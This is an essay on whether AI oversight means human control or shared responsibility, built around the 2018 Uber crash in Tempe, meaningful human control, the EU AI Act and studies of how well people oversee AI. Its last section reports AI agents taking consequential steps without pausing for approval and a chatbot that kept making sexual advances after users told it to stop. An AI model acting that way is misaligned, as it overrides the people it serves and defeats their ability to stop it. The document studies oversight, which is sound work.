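# Oversight of AI: control or shared responsibility

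## The question and the terms it needs

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching over an AI system to reduce the risk of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight written partly in response to that law. People agree much less on what oversight consists of. Some hold that it means being able to direct, correct and stop a system. Others hold that it means people and companies sharing responsibility for what the system does, and for the decision to build and use it at all. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 supports either view, depending on which findings a reader puts first.

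### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, at a spot with no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that determines the causes of transport accidents but does not assign fault or liability.

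The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the system disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second at that point, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, which was no longer possible. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

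Vasquez had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, and named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

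The NTSB also listed contributing factors, most of them Uber's. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, even though their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The division had no formal safety plan and nobody whose sole job was safety. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with those features on, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to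 cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

The legal outcomes for the operator and the company were very different. Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another county, reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. In her letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" by Uber but gave no reasons. Her decision not to charge the company did not amount to an acquittal. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers maintained that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. Because she pleaded guilty, that claim was never tested at trial.

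### Two readings of the same findings

This can be read as a failure of control. Uber had put Vasquez in the car to catch what the software missed. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but she was looking at a phone. The prosecutor took this view at the sentencing, saying that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", WSIU reported.

Another reading of Tempe is that the operator, engineers, company and regulator shared the failure. *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, opens with the case and argues that searching for a culprit is becoming less relevant. It proposes that organisations instead reconstruct together how everyone's decisions and assumptions led to the outcome. The article acknowledges a real risk that leaders who control the story could use the exercise to obscure who is accountable.

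More facts about the crash would probably not settle the matter, because each side can explain the other's evidence in its own terms. A believer in human control can treat the unwatched camera footage as a case of Uber losing control of its operators, and a believer in shared responsibility can treat the operator's phone as one neglected duty among several. Uber's response fits both views. It brought back the second operator, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also created a separate safety department and let any employee ask for testing to stop. When Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg without anyone touching the pedals. A believer in human control cannot credit a human with that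 result, though a believer in shared responsibility will reply that somebody had a duty to write the better software sooner.

### Control and oversight

Control is the power to start, limit, correct or stop what a system does, together with enough knowledge to use that power. Vasquez had the power throughout the drive along North Mill Avenue, but for about five of the last six seconds she lacked the knowledge, although nothing blocked her view.

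Oversight is a looser term than control. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) borrow a distinction from research on company boards, where overseeing means monitoring what others do rather than doing it oneself. They place control before or during a system's operation, and oversight either afterwards or at the level of policy. By that division, the brake pedal is a form of control, and so is Volvo's emergency braking, which is a limit that engineers set in advance. A supervisor who reviews last week's cabin video is doing oversight. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent a harm ultimately depends on control, because noticing a fault helps only if somebody can then act.

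Gaube and colleagues build the point into their definition: overseers monitor a system and also intervene, which takes both an understanding of when to act and the causal influence to do it. Yet the same definition lets an organisation spread this work over operators, experts, developers and compliance staff, and even over several organisations, so it does not simply hand the argument to the control side. It would be unfair to settle the dispute by definition anyway. Oversight is therefore best taken in the neutral sense of the opening sentence, with or without the power to intervene, and whether it requires control is part of what the two sides disagree about. (Some defenders of control ask for a good deal more than a brake pedal. Under the name "meaningful human control" they require that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that at least one suitably placed person understand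 it and be able to answer for it.)

An overseer is the person assigned to watch an AI system while it is in use. Vasquez oversaw the car, and her supervisors oversaw her, but only when they checked the video. In the United States, a federal agency regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. This division works well enough when a person is driving, but the NTSB observed that in a test car it may not be obvious whether the computer or the operator is in control, or whether they share control.

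### Responsibility before and after a harm

"Responsible" has at least two senses. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty, usually attached to a role, to guard against a kind of harm before it happens. Vasquez was trained to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and company rules barred her from using her phone. Her supervisors could check whether she complied. Backward-looking responsibility means having to answer, pay or take blame after the harm has happened. Vasquez faced it in court, and Uber faced it more quietly in the settlement.

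Moving from one direction to the other requires an argument. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of "responsibility": causing an event, having a role with duties, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. Someone's act or omission counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the event, so one crash can have many causes. Vasquez's inattention meets this test, and the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic braking does too if Volvo's simulations are roughly right. But causing an event or holding a role does not by itself make someone liable or blameworthy. Porter and colleagues warn that it can be scapegoating to argue that only the nearest human should bear the consequences.

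Vasquez was not a scapegoat in the plain sense of an innocent person punished for others. She broke a rule she knew, and the NTSB found that she would probably have had time to act. The remaining complaint is that nobody else faced a criminal charge.

Four further words do separate jobs in looking back, and ordinary speech runs them together.

Answerability is being open to a justified demand to explain and justify one's part in a harm. It does not imply blame. The engineers who held back hard braking for one second are answerable for that choice. They could give reasons for it, since experimental systems raise false alarms, and the NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable. Uber and Volvo could also explain that Volvo's braking was off because the two sets of radar shared frequencies and the brakes had no way of ranking competing commands. That explanation looks weaker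 because the companies had solved both problems by December 2018. Demanding reasons is useful partly because people can check them afterwards.

To blame someone is to hold a wrong against them, which is fair only if they could have known better and done otherwise. Vasquez could have put the phone away. But the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of attention that occurs when a person monitors a machine that rarely fails, and she had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. She is still to blame, but less so, and some of the blame belongs to a company that knew operators were using phones and left each of them alone in the car.

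Accountability is an arrangement in which an identified party must explain itself to another party that can judge it and impose consequences. Vasquez was accountable to her judge in this sense. Before the crash, Uber was not accountable to Arizona for its test plans. The state had no process for reviewing a developer's safety measures before testing began, so no official was in a position to ask how the company meant to keep a lone operator alert. The state imposed consequences eight days after Herzberg's death, when the governor ordered the suspension of Uber's testing. Uber was partly accountable to the NTSB, since it explained itself at length to a body that could judge the explanation but could only issue recommendations.

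Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Vasquez's sentence is a clear example. Uber's settlement is less clear, because a company may settle a claim without any court deciding that it owed the money. A family suing over such a death also could not have relied on the crash report, because federal law keeps NTSB reports out of civil actions for damages. So a party can be liable without much blame, or answerable without being liable, and a complaint that "no one was responsible" is unclear until the speaker specifies blame, answerability or liability.

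### The two views as claims

With the terms in place, each view can take a form that evidence could count against.

The control view: oversight succeeds to the extent that humans can direct and stop the system.

The shared-responsibility view: oversight succeeds to the extent that every contributing party carries and discharges a duty for the system.

Gaube and colleagues offer a measure of success that favours neither side, a fall in the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, the control view would lose support if people with real power to stop a system regularly failed to prevent harm, or if systems that nobody could interrupt were just as safe because of what other parties had done beforehand. The shared view would lose support if adding parties with duties left harm as common as before, or made it more common because each party relied on the rest. That last possibility is the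 worry about dilution, which means that accountability weakens as more parties become responsible.

Defenders of either claim can easily protect it from any such test. In the Tempe crash, a defender of control can say that Vasquez, being distracted, was never able to stop the car. But if "able to stop it" comes to mean "would in fact have stopped it", no accident can count against the view. A defender of shared responsibility can say of any crash that somebody must have neglected a duty. To test either claim, one has to state before the event what the human could see and reach and how long she had, or which party owed which duty, and then look at what happens.

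Each view can be a description, a moral claim or a policy for institutions, and confusion between these probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

| | Control view | Shared-responsibility view |
|---|---|---|
| Description | People who can intervene in a system do prevent harm | Outcomes depend on what many parties do |
| Moral claim | Humans ought to keep the power to stop the systems they use | Each contributor owes others care, and an explanation if harm follows |
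| Policy | Require a person who can take over | Give developers, users and regulators each a defined duty |

Arizona had relied almost entirely on the control policy. When Uber began testing there, the state's only requirement specific to operating an automated car was that someone, inside or outside it, should direct its movement if necessary. Uber met that requirement on the night of the crash. The NTSB's recommendations leaned towards shared responsibility. They asked federal regulators to collect and evaluate safety reports, Arizona to review applications before testing, and Uber to finish building a safety management system. Someone can favour those recommendations and still believe that a human should, morally, always be able to stop the car.

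Writers often slide from one row of the table to another. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East moves from a description, that it is difficult to name a single culprit, to a policy of building shared accounts instead of assigning blame. The description is itself doubtful, since a court did convict one person. The slide in the other direction is no better. Humans monitor machines badly, but this fact about attention does not imply that nobody should have the power to stop them.

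At Vasquez's sentencing, the prosecutor spoke of the operator's duty. The defence lawyer, as WSIU reported, spoke of steps that Uber had failed to take and asked for a lighter sentence. Both could be right about the facts. Uber's failures are a reason for leniency if they made Vasquez's task harder, as the removal of the second operator did. Uber's share of responsibility is not in itself a reason for leniency, unless responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that more for Uber means less for Vasquez.

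## Oversight as control: what it requires and why it is defended

The prosecutor in the Tempe case assumed that a driver with a working brake pedal controls the car. Many defenders of human control would say that Vasquez needed more than a pedal, though they disagree about what else. Their ideas of control range from a hand on the wheel to an arrangement in which no human has to be watching.

### From direct operation to supervision

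Direct operation is the strictest notion of control. When the driver of an ordinary car turns the wheel, the car turns, and she sees at once whether it has turned enough. Nobody needs to oversee the car separately, because she causes almost everything it does.

Automation replaces most of this with instructions and reports. Sheridan (2021), in *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, compared a person in charge of automated equipment to a supervisor of human staff, who gives directives, leaves the details to others and receives summary reports. Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five successive functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. A nurse using an infusion pump performs all five. She decides what the patient should receive, enters the dose and rate, checks the display, stops the pump if the patient reacts badly, and sets it differently next time.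 The pump runs by itself between these steps, but she still controls it because her actions reliably change what it does.

Uber had split up these functions. Its engineers did the planning and teaching, and learning depended partly on supervisors who rarely watched the cabin video. Vasquez's job was only to monitor and intervene. She was in a weaker position than the nurse because she had not chosen the settings and had less idea of what the machine would do next. Experiments on overseers can test how well people cope with such a position.

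### Meaningful human control

The loosest notion of control, "meaningful human control", came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Its principle is that people must keep control of decisions to kill so that they are responsible for them. The phrase entered political and legal argument before anyone had a detailed theory of it, and its meaning in law remains vague and contested, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

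They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's proposal, made in the philosophical debate about free will, that a person controls her action if the process that produces it would often let her recognise good reasons and sometimes lead her to act on them. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, illustrates this with a drug addict whose craving is irresistible. She does what she wants, but she is not in control, because no reason, however good, would make her stop.

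Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the idea to a machine together with the people and organisations around it, and proposed two conditions. "Tracking" requires this whole arrangement to respond demonstrably to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to understand what it can and cannot do, to know that others may rightly hold her to account for it, and to be able to do what her role demands.

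Neither condition requires anyone to watch. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) allow that a self-driving car could be under meaningful human control without a supervisor if it kept to a dedicated lane with signs it could read and fairly predictable traffic. They doubt that an autonomous machine could qualify on today's battlefields. Meaningful human control is more demanding than Sheridan's notion in another respect, because a working stop button does not satisfy it if the person holding it cannot tell when to press.

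### Tracking and tracing in the Tempe crash

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the theory to the Tempe crash. In their view, the legal case relied on a narrow notion of control, under which Vasquez was in control of the car because it would have responded to her foot.

Tracking gives a wider answer. The relevant fact on North Mill Avenue was that a woman was crossing the road, and the relevant reason was to avoid killing her. Uber's software was not equipped to respond properly. That alone does not breach the tracking condition, because a human in the arrangement may respond instead. An attentive operator would probably have done so, but Vasquez did not. Uber had also removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, either of which might have made up for her failure. So the arrangement as a whole failed to track the reason that mattered most.

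Santoni de Sio and Mecacci then find that the car's behaviour reflected Uber's intention to develop its technology by testing unready features on public roads, and Arizona's wish to attract technology companies. They conclude that Uber and Arizona both played a part in controlling the car, bear some culpability at first sight, and owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

Veluwenkamp found an ambiguity in this way of using the condition. A motivating reason is whatever moves somebody to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who carries an umbrella because they falsely believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. If tracking concerns motivating reasons, the Tempe car tracked Uber's reasons rather well, since the company wanted test miles on public roads and got them. The car fails the condition only if tracking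 concerns normative reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because the addict's craving is also a motivating reason, and responding to it does not put her in control.

This seems right, but it makes the condition harder for an engineer to apply. A company can write down its own intentions, but people disagree about which facts count as reasons, and for whom. Veluwenkamp adds that under some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, everyone has the same reasons. If one of those theories is true, tracking cannot help show who is responsible, which is what its defenders want to use it for.

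Tracing concerns people's capacities. It is meant to prevent both scapegoating, where someone is blamed for what she had no fair chance to avoid, and impunity, where nobody has all the capacities that fair blame requires. Vasquez seems to be the person tracing requires, since she knew her job and the rules, but she may not have been able to keep watching, alone, on a route she knew well. Uber's managers had less excuse, since they could have put a second person back in the car.

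The Tempe case may therefore pass the tracing test despite its terrible outcome, which suggests that requiring "at least one" person is a weak standard. A company could meet it with one well-informed manager and leave everyone else in ignorance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further than the original wording and want everyone with a relevant role to have the skill and motivation to fill it.

### Where control stops

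Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by when and at what level each happens. They also divide oversight into an active form, in which people watch a system as it runs and can step in, and a passive form, in which people wait for an alert, hear appeals or review the results. Active oversight is hard to tell from control. An inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line is overseeing the system if the system is just the line, but she is part of its control if the system includes the inspection. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, as long as management states what the supervision is for and how it works.

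For Manheim and Homewood, control requires either that engineers can define in advance what the system may do or that a person can judge and act in time. Fuel injection in a car runs too fast for a person, so engineers build in limits, which works because they know the whole system. A language model that rewrites part of a large program is harder to control, because often even the program's maintainers do not understand all the effects of a change. Watching the changes as they happen therefore achieves little, though tests may catch some faults. Manheim and Homewood are also scornful of the employee who gives an automated process "a veneer of human oversight" because her only job is to approve what the machine has already worked out.

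### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union has put much of the control view into law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that make high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

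Besides understanding the system, the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide against using it at all, and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. The rule is stricter for systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions for policing, migration and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

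These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

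In Sheridan's terms, Article 14 is mostly about monitoring and intervening. It requires more than Arizona's rule for test cars did, but it does not test whether overseers prevent harm. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act presents human oversight as effective without evidence and leaves standards bodies to decide what makes it meaningful. The Act is also not purely a control rule, because it divides duties between the maker, which must provide the means of oversight, and the organisation using the system, which must supply competent people to carry it out.

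### The argument from responsibility

Why insist on control at all? The best-known argument starts from responsibility.

1. A person is responsible only for what she could control and foresee.
2. Learning systems act in ways that nobody controls or foresees.
3. So these systems cause harms for which nobody is responsible.
4. So oversight must restore human control.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, supplied the premises of the argument for human control but did not draw its conclusion. He argued that programmers who write explicit instructions determine what a machine will do, but the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot predict its behaviour, even in principle, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible for it. Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow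 argued in 2007 that armies should give up autonomous weapons that leave nobody responsible, because the law of war requires that someone be justly responsible for the deaths. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hoped to avoid both outcomes by designing systems that stay under meaningful human control.

"Responsible" covers several things here, as it did in Tempe, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps.

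| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis that she reached with AI |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decision to citizens | A welfare agency whose software supplier cannot or will not say why the software failed |
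| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | A manager who thinks that the harmful effects of her product are not her concern |

Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. The other gaps match answerability, accountability and forward-looking responsibility fairly closely, and closing one may leave the rest open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability long before learning machines existed, and that AI adds opacity to them. They think the gaps matter because people who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people who are angry but have no fair target may turn on a scapegoat.

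### Objections to the argument

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, argues that responsibility does not require control. In its main example, a driver who knows that she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car then, but she is still responsible because she knew of the risk, was able to weigh it, and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for the civilians it kills.

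A defender of control can answer that the driver did control whether she drove. The first claim then needs rewording so that earlier control is enough. This concedes a lot, because if responsibility arises when someone decides to deploy a system, people most need the power and knowledge to decide well at that moment, and a stop button matters less. However, the chapter still requires foresight, and accepts that nobody may be responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

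Nobody can predict every decision of a learning system, but the kinds of accident are limited, and anyone who uses a self-driving car knows that it might hit a cyclist. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci partly agree. They say that a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads can be culpable for that decision, even if she could not have predicted the particular crash. The reply is that such general foresight is not enough for culpability, since every driver knows that people die on the roads, and that does not make every driver culpable when somebody does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who warned that unpredictable behaviour in AI may defeat the law's usual assumptions about intention, knowledge and foreseeability.

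The second claim is true of some systems but false of Uber's car, at least that night. Cars commonly encounter pedestrians away from crosswalks, and the software failed because its designers had not allowed for one, rather than because of anything it had learned.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is contradictory. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, yet no human is open to blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it, so it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the definition.

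The middle step is open to doubt, since a debtor who has lost all her money still seems to have a reason to repay. A family that finds nobody to blame for a death will also get little from learning that blame was never fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain more convincingly why people see gaps where there are none. Some harms are accidents. In other cases, people look only at "operators", who act directly, and overlook "enablers", such as designers, managers and regulators. If a factory's safety officers fail to install a safeguard and a machine injures a worker, the machine's operators may have an excuse, but the officers do not. The same reasoning answers the fear that companies could hide behind a gap, because a company that sets up a machine to escape blame is to blame for doing so.

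Having many people involved is not the same as having nobody responsible, either. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized near Zeebrugge in March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. One crew member had left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. The handbook chapter treats this as a case where several people were responsible and it was hard to say who was responsible for what. A defender of the gap may reply that responsibility which nobody can assign is not worth much in practice. That is a fair worry, but it tells against shared responsibility at least as much as it supports control. (The philosopher Maximilian Kiener also rejects the gap, as part of a case for sharing responsibility.)

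Other critics accept the gap but deny that it calls for more control. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller observed in 2016 that society tolerates the occasional collapse of a bridge or building when everyone took reasonable precautions. They would tolerate such failures in AI too, if its makers reduced both the total risk and the risk to each person and kept failures as rare as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes AI can have standards of care comparable to the settled ones engineers have for bridges, and nobody yet knows whether it can. They also object to letting experts alone set the standard, noting that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying exclusively on the profession's opinion.

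The handbook chapter goes further and questions what blame is for. If blame is meant to prevent a repetition, a programmer may be able to fix the fault without anyone being punished. If it is meant to affirm the victim's worth, a funeral also does that. The point about repair is sound, although somebody has to be motivated to look for the fault. The comparison with funerals is weaker, because a funeral honours the dead without acknowledging that anyone wronged them.

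The gap might also be closed by a no-fault scheme, which would compensate victims whoever caused the harm, or by explainable software, which would show how a system reached its output. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider neither sufficient, because a rich company can simply pay, and an explanation after a crash does not mean that anyone could have prevented it. They are right, but a believer in shared responsibility could accept most of their own remedy, which includes professional training, public explanation and a map of everyone with a part in the system. The argument from responsibility therefore gives less support to control over shared responsibility than its last line suggests.

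### Harms that nobody can undo

Defenders of control do not need to show that responsibility gaps exist. Even if someone is responsible for every harm an AI system causes, holding them responsible will come too late to remedy some harms.

Manheim and Homewood contrast this with a bank, which catches some fraud as it happens and finds the rest afterwards, often in time to reverse the payment. Reviewing fraud afterwards works well because the bank can undo the harm cheaply. In Tempe, Uber settled with the family and Arizona suspended the tests, but neither step could undo Herzberg's death. Manheim and Homewood conclude that passive oversight is not enough to prevent loss of control of AI systems. They are most concerned about systems whose accidents can kill, and about more general systems that could cause larger disasters.

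Accountability can deter harm, since people who expect to answer for a harm take more care beforehand. Manheim and Homewood say that reviewing failures gives managers an incentive to reduce risk, helps to prevent repetition and warns other firms. But they add that firms also have incentives to hide their failures, or at least not to look for them very hard. Deterrence also prevents a harm only by getting somebody to exercise control, for example by fitting a better brake or hiring a second operator. And it presupposes that somebody will be left to answer for the harm, which is doubtful if the disaster is large enough.

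The argument is strong, but it supports prevention, and prevention does not always need a person ready to intervene. Volvo's automatic braking would probably have done more for Herzberg than a slightly more attentive operator. Manheim and Homewood would count such a brake as control, even though no human intervenes when it works. Stopping a system can also cause harm. An infusion pump that halts may leave a patient without a drug she needs, which is presumably why Article 14 specifies a "safe state" and not just a stop. Defenders of shared responsibility can also assign duties that apply before harm occurs, as proposals for anticipatory oversight do.

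### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reject responsibility gaps and argue for control on the grounds that the real problem is a "control gap". An agent has a control gap when its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that cannot do this should be built to behave as if it could.

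They use two drivers to show that a control gap depends on the level of risk rather than the outcome. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely, because he exposed other people to a risk that nobody should have to accept. A sober, careful driver who hits someone because the sun dazzled her has no control gap, however terrible the result. When the agent is a machine, its enablers have a duty to keep the risk acceptable, and they are at fault as soon as they neglect it. On this account, Uber was already in the wrong during drives that ended without incident, and a regulator could have said so without waiting for a death.

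One objection is that the account would approve any machine that makes fewer mistakes than a human. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that the acceptable level of risk can differ between kinds of agent. People may forgive flaws that come with being human but not similar flaws in a machine that somebody could have built better. This answers the objection, but somebody must still decide how much stricter the standard for machines should be, a difficulty Simpson and Müller also faced.

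Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object to unacceptable risk. They do not argue that lack of control is an evil in itself, though some defenders of control may feel that a machine nobody could stop would be objectionable however safe it was. They list four ways to reduce the risk. Makers can try to give a machine moral agency, give its operators meaningful human control, or surround it with safety barriers. Regulators can restrict where it works, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Barriers and restrictions reduce the need for control without giving anyone more of it. Someone who accepts this argument should want a person able to intervene wherever the risk would otherwise be too high, but could do without one for a car that keeps to its own lane.

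## Evidence on how well people control AI systems

Control that relies on a person watching a running system assumes that the person will notice errors and can correct them. Governments have often written this assumption into policy without asking for evidence that it is true.

### Green's critique and later work

In 2022 Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, which tended to call for limits on fully automated decisions and for human discretion. But the research he drew on suggested that people supervise AI systems badly. He argued that institutions should show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) summarise his critique in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, and add that other critics find it ironic that developers often build AI to outperform human experts and the same experts then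 end up checking it.

In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants read the files of people awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and made a decision about each person. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make participants more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled many experiments on people working with AI. It found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Outdoing the better of the two is a high bar for an overseer. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of success: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and "synergy", in which human and AI together outdo either alone. For oversight, the most important comparison is between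 the pair and the same machine running unwatched. A pair that falls short of synergy can still do better than the machine by itself, provided the human was the better of the two.

Studies since then have found some striking failures of oversight and some cases where a human clearly helped. These results are easier to understand if we look at what the overseer lacked in each case.

### Four conditions

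Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

"Causal power" is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot may need a stop button, while software that ranks university applicants may only need a reviewer who can overrule it. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", which only seems to give the overseer influence.

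An overseer has "epistemic access" if she knows enough about the situation to tell that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it, though she can be ignorant of much else.

"Self-control" means a person can decide on an action and follow through. A seizure or severe lack of sleep takes it away, and a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander may do the same.

"Fitting intentions" means the overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees an admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

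On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. If she also has fitting intentions, she is effective at reducing it.

### Causal power

AI agents are systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions on their own, such as editing files or buying things on websites. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 cases in which agents had failed. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, often because the agent took an important step without pausing for approval. In another 42, someone tried to intervene or take over but failed. For instance, users of the chatbot Replika reported that it kept making sexual advances after they had told it to stop.

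At least 593 of the cases involved neither problem, so the lack of a way to stop the agent is probably not the usual problem. The collection contains only failures, so it cannot show how often people stopped an agent in time. When people see a mistake and can correct it, they often do. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who broke an agent out of a loop, carried out a few steps for it and then let it continue. Some stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors.

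*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that a person could steer did better than agents working alone. This is evidence for the control view, although the people in those studies were helping with the task as well as guarding against harm.

### Epistemic access

Noticing the mistake is harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, edit it and run their own examples, so they had the means to find and fix the defects.

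Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases people did some checking beyond what the study required, so laziness explains little of this. But they often checked the wrong thing. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 cases people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not see what it meant.

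People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. This does not prove that slower checking works better, because repairing a defect also takes time. Skill seems to have helped. The six beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though these are tiny groups. Feedback may have helped too. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and their success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They aimed their checks better in the second round but did not check more often.

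The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to justify more effort. Success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall rate of 39 percent is not a reliable guide to other work. The finding about confidence is more worrying, because an organisation that asks its overseers whether they checked properly will often hear a sincere yes from people who missed the error.

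Wrong advice can also make experts worse than they would be alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers rated 20 percent of mammograms correctly, down from 80 percent, and the most experienced rated 46 percent correctly, down from 82 percent. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases and did not come from a real product, so the size of the effect in a hospital may be quite different.

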